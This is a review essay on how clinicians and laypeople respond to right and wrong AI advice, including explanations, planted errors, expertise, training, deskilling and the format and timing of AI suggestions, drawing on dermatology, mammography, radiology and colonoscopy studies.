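*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment on skin disease in which the effect of a language model's explanations depended on who was reading them. The explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, laypeople would gain on average from any system that is right more than about 62% of the time. A trial of such a system that reported only average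 accuracy would show an improvement without showing how much accuracy fell when the AI was wrong.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the same experiment from MIT IMES, an institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation contains fewer claims that could be false, so it is easier to write one for a wrong answer. The primary care clinicians in the experiment did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the ChatGPT trial that NEJM Clinician describes, however, physicians scored significantly lower when the advice contained planted errors, even after 20 hours of training in AI.

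### Rationales and useful overrides

The clearest evidence that a rationale can discourage people from correcting an AI comes from outside medicine. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care should advance to the next round. Some decided alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

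Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, meaning facts a screener could check. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts, but the "experts" were people who worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, so they did not necessarily know much about health care.

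This fits the idea that people rely on plausibility when they lack firmer evidence. A screener can look up whether a proposal has a working prototype, but not whether the idea is original enough. A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), attributes the extra agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria. Consistency is a poor guide to correctness in text from a language model, because the model can be consistently wrong.

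More agreement did not lead to better decisions. The researchers compared the screeners' choices with those of four human experts. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than people alone, and rationales brought no further improvement. In the newest version of the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including for proposals that the four experts wanted to keep.

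The researchers call it a "productive override" when someone rejects a wrong recommendation. According to a passage quoted by Wright, rationales suppressed such overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification." Yet overall agreement was roughly 75% both with and without rationales, compared with 54% between GPT-4 and the people who never saw its recommendations, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research. An organization that tracked only how often its reviewers agreed with the AI would therefore have missed that one group was rejecting more good proposals.

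The "errors" in this experiment are disagreements with a panel of four, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have succeeded. A few of the overrides that the rationales prevented might not have improved the decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups is still informative because the panel's standard was the same for both.

Lane and colleagues' mouse-tracking data complicate the result, because screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to override the model, particularly when they had a written rationale. A rationale may give an engaged reader something specific to disagree with, or screeners who already disagreed may have looked for grounds to say so. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, doubt led screeners to read more closely, rather than close reading leading them to doubt.

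### Wrong labels without any reasons

People can keep believing an AI's wrong answer even when the AI doesn't explain it and the evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an online panel to recruit 241 people who said they were practicing physicians, and analyzed the results of the 223 who passed the attention checks. For each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, participants decided whether to treat and then learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, without giving reasons.

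The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
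| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover, simply because more of the first group got an effective drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients were untreated.

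That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. The groups differed in how often the physicians saw treatment and recovery together, roughly 16 times in the first group and 8 in the second. Vinas and colleagues suggest that such coincidences create an illusion of cause and effect. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the useless drug to more patients also tended to rate it as more effective.

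The results are more informative about misleading labels than about trust in AI. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, and in the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug. The participants also had almost none of the information a doctor would normally have about a patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. A doctor with a patient history and some knowledge of how the drug works would have more reasons to doubt a label. Still, a reviewer who acts on a wrong answer may later see outcomes that seem to confirm it, so experience alone may not correct the mistake.

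### When explanations do expose errors

But explanations may also help reviewers catch errors, because they can look for flaws in the reasoning, whereas a bare answer gives them nothing to check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with different kinds of AI help. With explanations from a language model, they accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates for any kind of help tested. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the model on its own.

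These explanations made people more likely both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, so they did more than make people compliant. People still accepted 52.5% of the wrong answers. They were 1.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. That ratio is better than the 1.35 for doctors reading GPT-5's abstracts but well below the 3.2 in the favorable column of the Bayes example.

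An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader who doubts a step can check it against a few sentences on the same page, which is impossible with an invented clinical finding. For readers to catch errors, checking the explanation also has to be easier than doing the task. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which checking was as hard as the task itself, and people accepted the AI's decision instead of examining its explanation.

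The error must also show in the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, inconsistencies in explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers. But reviewers can't count on finding inconsistencies, because a model can get better at avoiding them without becoming more accurate. There is little evidence from clinicians. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that recognizes genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions lowered users' confidence more when they came with an explanation, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference.

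Noticing even a real flaw in the reasoning helps a reader judge the answer only if the flaw makes the answer more likely to be wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted a person's gender and others highlighted information relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

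## Whether expertise and training protect against wrong advice

Experienced specialists follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they still follow much of it. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The evidence that training helps is weaker. Planted errors misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and no published trial appears to have taught specialists to find errors in AI explanations and compared them with untrained colleagues.

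### Radiologists with different levels of experience

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

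| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated an average of about 2.4 of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists about 5.5. They may have noticed more of the wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category got no credit.

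When the suggestions were right, the groups differed by less than three percentage points in accuracy. If an AI were right 95% of the time and the radiologists responded as they did here, the inexperienced group would rate 76.7% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 80.5%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would find a difference of about four points and miss the 26-point gap on cases where the AI was wrong.

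The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. If a radiologist working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, a fall from 80% with good suggestions to 20% with bad ones would combine a 20-point benefit with a 40-point loss. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

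A smaller study that Sánchez reviews includes the missing comparison. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

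### How experience helps

A study of trainee radiologists suggests that experienced readers resist wrong advice more by telling it apart from good advice than by distrusting AI in general. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 15 written breast imaging cases to 20 residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

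ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. The researchers also prepared a second version of each case with a wrong estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound one. Each resident saw only one version of each case, then chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

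| Residents and task | Correct when the estimate was sound | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage, BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage group. Because the advanced residents trusted sound estimates more and wrong ones less, they seem to have been better at telling the two apart (a higher d′ in signal detection terms), not just more willing to object.

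The early-stage residents' results also show that good advice can hide a lack of skill. When the AI's estimate was sound, they chose the right next step for 92% of the malignant cases but the right BI-RADS category for only 44%, so some of them were probably getting the next step from the AI. When the estimate was wrong, they chose the right next step for only 48%. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

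With only ten residents in each group, these results are imprecise. The advanced group's accuracy on the next step fell by 1.3 points when the estimate was wrong, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8.5-point gain to an 11.2-point fall. The groups differed in general seniority as well as breast training, so it is unclear which one helped.

The residents had an easier task than Dratsch's radiologists, so their results don't show that a few years of residency protect people better than a career in radiology. The residents read descriptions of images, so someone had already picked out the relevant findings, while the radiologists had to find them in the mammograms. Many of the wrong estimates were also far off, and the residents answered an online form without supervision, so they could take their time or look things up. Experience probably helps most when the evidence against the AI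 is clear to someone who knows what it means. In the skin disease experiment described earlier, physicians also resisted wrong explanations better than laypeople. Columbia DBMI attributes this to physicians using an explanation to check their own thinking.

### Differences between individual specialists

Experience is a poor predictor of how a particular specialist will respond to an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, with 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with a model's predictions and 14.3 days with explanations added, though this last improvement could easily be due to chance.

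The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of the model's training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they have seen at 30 weeks. Some participants became more accurate with these explanations, and others became less accurate. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that predicted who would benefit, including age, clinical experience and earlier attitudes to AI. Only participants' opinions afterwards were informative, as those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk. With ten people, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor, so experience may still matter. But they also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that years of experience did not clearly predict which clinicians would respond well to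 AI predictions.

The participants were experts in ultrasound but not in this task. Nicolson and colleagues note that they had not been trained for it, since current practice relies on measuring the fetus. They also had good reason to defer to the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. Two of them agreed with it on every image in both AI stages, which probably improved their scores but would not have protected against its errors. A hospital that treats similar staff as expert reviewers might therefore be relying on expertise they don't have.

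### Doctors trained in AI literacy

The main trial of AI-trained doctors, published in NEJM AI and summarized by NEJM Clinician, offered 44 physicians optional ChatGPT advice. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives the details. The physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

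The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Everyone could use ordinary medical references and consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

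| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, so two accounts of the trial can give different figures without either being wrong.

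Reading flawed advice probably lowered scores more than these averages suggest. If the planted errors affected only the three vignettes with flawed advice, an average loss of 14 points across all six means a loss of about 28 points on those three. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the vignettes with flawed advice. This estimate is rough because physicians may have consulted the advice more for some vignettes than for others.

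The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Without the course, physicians might have lost 28 points instead of 14, which would mean the training halved the damage. They might also have lost the same 14 points, which would mean it had no effect, or fewer, if the course made physicians more comfortable relying on AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some of each group flawed advice.

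The study also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect good advice helping the comparison group instead of errors causing harm.

Other studies of AI training have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomized trial of 60 physicians, all trained in AI. Hayden and colleagues gave 185 medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI before they worked through a case with a chatbot, but they describe no comparison group that skipped the lecture. These students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. Both the 65 who became more accurate with the chatbot and the 26 who became less accurate reported more influence from AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

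Courses about AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it came from a supposed human expert as when the same advice came from an AI. If doctors are misled about as easily by a colleague, learning more about the disease may help them more than learning how language models work.

### Practice at finding errors

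A more direct approach would be to have specialists review AI explanations with planted errors, then show them which errors they missed. No randomized trial appears to have tested this in specialists, so its effect is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of reviewers, and it is mixed. The programmers described earlier repaired more silent defects after feedback on their first solutions, but that experiment had no control group. The *BMJ* trial compared trained peer reviewers with untrained ones, and training had only small effects. Dratsch has suggested to the RSNA, a radiology society, that teaching users how an AI system reasons could reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

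A trial of error-finding practice would also need to measure false alarms, because doctors who practice on a set of explanations, half of them wrong, may learn to flag more explanations whether they are right or wrong. At the general practice trainees' d′ of about 0.4, doctors who caught 60% of the wrong answers would also flag more than 40% of the right ones.

### Loss of skill after using AI

If experience is the best protection against wrong advice, it matters whether regular use of AI erodes the skills that experience builds. The research so far concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. These studies measure how many polyps doctors find without AI, not how many AI errors they catch, but noticing a polyp that the AI has missed takes much the same skill.

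Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 10.5).

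Other changes at the centers could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture.

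Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, less often than they had without AI in the first period. Their skill may have declined, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

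| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

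Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A third study fits this explanation less well. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without, over three years. Like the Polish doctors, they worked unassisted during a period when they also used AI. Yet without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the rates of those who had started low did not change significantly. However, the study was not randomized, and over three years the doctors could again have improved through ordinary learning.

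Even if AI caused the fall in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months, and they use this to discount other influences over time. But it also makes a rapid loss of skill from AI less likely. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and less motivated without it.

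## How the format and timing of an explanation change what experts catch

A hospital can change how an AI presents its reasons and when doctors see them, even though it can't quickly give its doctors more experience. In a randomized trial of three formats, radiologists were most accurate when the model explained its diagnosis step by step. But most of their advantage over radiologists who saw little more than the answer came from cases where the model was right. The two groups followed the model's wrong answers about equally often.

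### Three formats for the same cases

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, typing an answer instead of choosing from a menu, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation ("answer only"), a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain-of-thought explanation that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in.

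| | Answer only | Ranked list | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
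| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis listed.

Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the answer only (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list (3.2 to 16.3). The formats ranked in the same order among subspecialists reading cases from their own field, with gains over no AI of 13.0 points for chain-of-thought, 7.9 for the answer only and 3.7 for the list.

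### Did the reasoning expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helped radiologists accept GPT-4's right answers and correct its wrong ones. The data support the first claim better than the second. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in about 28% of cases when they saw only its answer and 30% when they saw its chain-of-thought. Given the group sizes, that is 34 of 120 assessments and 28 of 92.

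Most of the 7.2-point difference comes from cases that GPT-4 got right. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only an answer. Radiologists followed at least 90.8% of the correct chain-of-thought diagnoses, which contributed at least 72.6 points to their accuracy (0.80 × 90.8). They followed at most 90.1% of the correct answer-only diagnoses, which contributed at most 67.6 points (0.75 × 90.1). The difference of at least 5 points leaves at most about 2 points for cases in which a radiologist reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong one from GPT-4.

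Radiologists in both groups departed from GPT-4's diagnosis about 70% of the time when it was wrong. When it was right, they departed from it 6% to 9% of the time with chain-of-thought and 10% to 19% with the answer only. The reasoning may therefore have improved their judgment, but mainly by making them less likely to reject correct diagnoses. Deferring to GPT-4 would also have raised their scores, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

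The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is a regression that controls for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the answer only (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5), so GPT-4's one extra right answer can't explain the whole advantage. But the regression pools the cases GPT-4 got right with those it got wrong, so a greater willingness to accept right answers could produce the same result.

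Other adjustments weakened the evidence that chain-of-thought worked better than showing the answer alone. When the researchers controlled for radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, chain-of-thought was 15.1 points better than no AI, but its lead over the answer alone was significant only at the 10% level. When they controlled for decision time and the length of the output and of the radiologists' replies, that lead shrank to 2.5 points. The second adjustment is hard to interpret because each format had a characteristic length, so a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of length and visible reasoning.

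In another check, the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. This made GPT-4 equally accurate in every format, and chain-of-thought then had no significant advantage. Radiologists' accuracy was about 94% with chain-of-thought, 96% with the list and apparently 90% with the answer only. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and radiologists are unlikely to have scored so high unless GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. If it was, they had almost no errors to catch. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the check removes the cases in which AI help made the most difference. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that reasoning exposes errors.

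### Why the ranked list did badly

Radiologists shown a ranked list of possible diagnoses gave the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, at least twice the rate for the other formats. This happened even though doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. They cite research in which people shown fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches, underestimate the causes left out. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in three, and omitted it in four. The last three entries on each list were therefore always wrong, and gave radiologists more to consider without improving their chance of finding the right answer.

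This may not be the whole reason, because the errors also differed between formats. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, but in only four or five with the other formats. Some of the list's extra errors may have been unusually plausible. For the woman with the mass in her eye socket, the list began with metastatic carcinoma, which is close to the correct diagnosis of metastatic melanoma. A radiologist working alone might well have written "metastatic carcinoma" too, but with the list, that answer would count as following wrong advice. To measure the effect of the list itself, researchers would have to show the same wrong diagnosis with and without alternatives below it.

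### The same diagnosis with different explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the explanation while keeping the diagnosis the same. *Nature Medicine* published this skin disease experiment, mentioned in earlier sections, in August 2026. An image model made each diagnosis, and participants saw it with a confidence score only, with a heat map, with three similar images, or with written reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The researchers told GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked for a few short bullet points justifying it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

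The 623 laypeople decided whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for an average of six years, had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images of various skin diseases. The AI got an average of 9.5 of these right. The table shows how accuracy changed with AI help, in percentage points. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis they listed.

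| Help shown | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Compared with showing laypeople the answer alone, adding written reasons increased the benefit of a right answer by 4.8 points and the harm of a wrong one by 6.5 points. Neither increase was significant on its own, but the gap between right and wrong cases was significantly wider with written reasons (P = 0.035).

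GPT-4V rarely invented features of the skin. In one case, the image model mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. That is a warning sign of melanoma, but some benign moles have it too. A layperson who checked the statement against the picture could have agreed with it and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but stable accuracy doesn't mean physicians spotted the errors. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

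The physicians also passed over many of the AI's right answers. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and their list of three included the right one about 60% of the time. Since the AI was right in roughly 80% of cases, physicians must have left at least a quarter of its right diagnoses off their lists. Their resistance to wrong advice may therefore reflect a general reluctance to follow the AI as well as an ability to spot its errors.

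Clinicians did best on average with a prediction and no explanation, as MIT IMES reports, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. Physicians' confidence appeared to match their accuracy better with written explanations, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

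To compare people with different amounts of training, the researchers also tested 320 medical students on the physicians' cases. They called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. But this is a poor measure of deference on such a hard task. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of the two or three images the AI got wrong would miss all of them about three-quarters of the time, even without looking at the AI's advice on them.

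### Advice before or after one's own judgment

The skin disease experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half diagnosed each image alone, then reconsidered with the advice. The others saw the advice before giving their first answer, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 percentage points for laypeople and 2.0 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

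Seeing the AI first seemed to increase deference. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written reasons. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so 19 points is about four people, and the weakness of the deference measure applies here too.

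The data don't justify Xu and colleagues' description of the result as "clear evidence" for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The preprint's abstract says that showing AI advice first worsened outcomes when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the published version, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, is worded more cautiously and says that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. The two groups also differed in more than order, because only the people who began alone could see the AI's advice when they made their final decision.

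Other evidence favors early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues in which general practitioners saw diagnostic suggestions for simulated patients. Suggestions given before the doctors formed a hypothesis made their diagnoses more accurate, while later suggestions made little difference.

The two findings are compatible if advice influences people more when they see it early, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that showing advice first raises accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. Early advice would then raise average accuracy only if the AI were right more than 80% of the time, but it would make the AI's errors harder to catch however accurate the AI was. One order could therefore do better in a trial that compares average accuracy, and the other in a trial of error detection. These figures are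 hypothetical, since nobody appears to have measured both effects in the same group of specialists.

### Adding the reasoning after the answer

Physicians who make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's may still respond poorly when the AI is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from real admission records. Seven physicians came from each of four levels, from doctors who had just finished their residency to consultant blood specialists. They gave their own diagnosis first, then could revise it after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and again after seeing the model's reasoning and analysis.

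Physicians' diagnoses improved significantly after they saw the suggestions, but seeing the reasoning brought no significant further gain. Only the less experienced doctors and those from other fields clearly benefited. The blood specialists were accurate before they saw any advice, so they had less room to improve.

Some of the model's lists did not contain the right diagnosis, and Yu and colleagues call these "biased". When physicians saw a biased list, their answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse. The odds ratio was 45.9 after they saw the list and 54.2 after they saw the reasoning, so the reasoning did not undo the effect. The confidence intervals are very wide (about 6 to 5,868 and 7 to 6,921), which usually means that almost nobody improved after a biased list.

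That result is much less surprising than the odds ratios make it look. To improve, a physician had to think of a rare disease that was missing from both their own first answer and the AI's ten suggestions. The analysis also groups physicians who kept their own wrong diagnosis with those who gave up a right one, so it can't show how often the AI misled them. It does show a limit of visible reasoning, since explaining why ten diseases are plausible may not help the reader think of others.

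Physicians rated the biased outputs as less useful, but they did so after the researchers had told them the correct diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show that the physicians noticed the problem in time.

### An adviser during the consultation

In these experiments, the facts of the case were fixed before the AI gave its advice. In a real consultation, early advice can also change which questions the doctor asks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that listens to the conversation and continually updates its advice. The system shows possible diagnoses with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to perform. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the system.

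Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 140 with the system and 120 without, on deliberately difficult cases. They could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. The adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% without the system to 74.6% with it. The share with a correct first diagnosis rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the system.

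The system also ran when physicians could not see it, so the researchers could measure how often physicians would have agreed with its main suggestion anyway. The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched that suggestion.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
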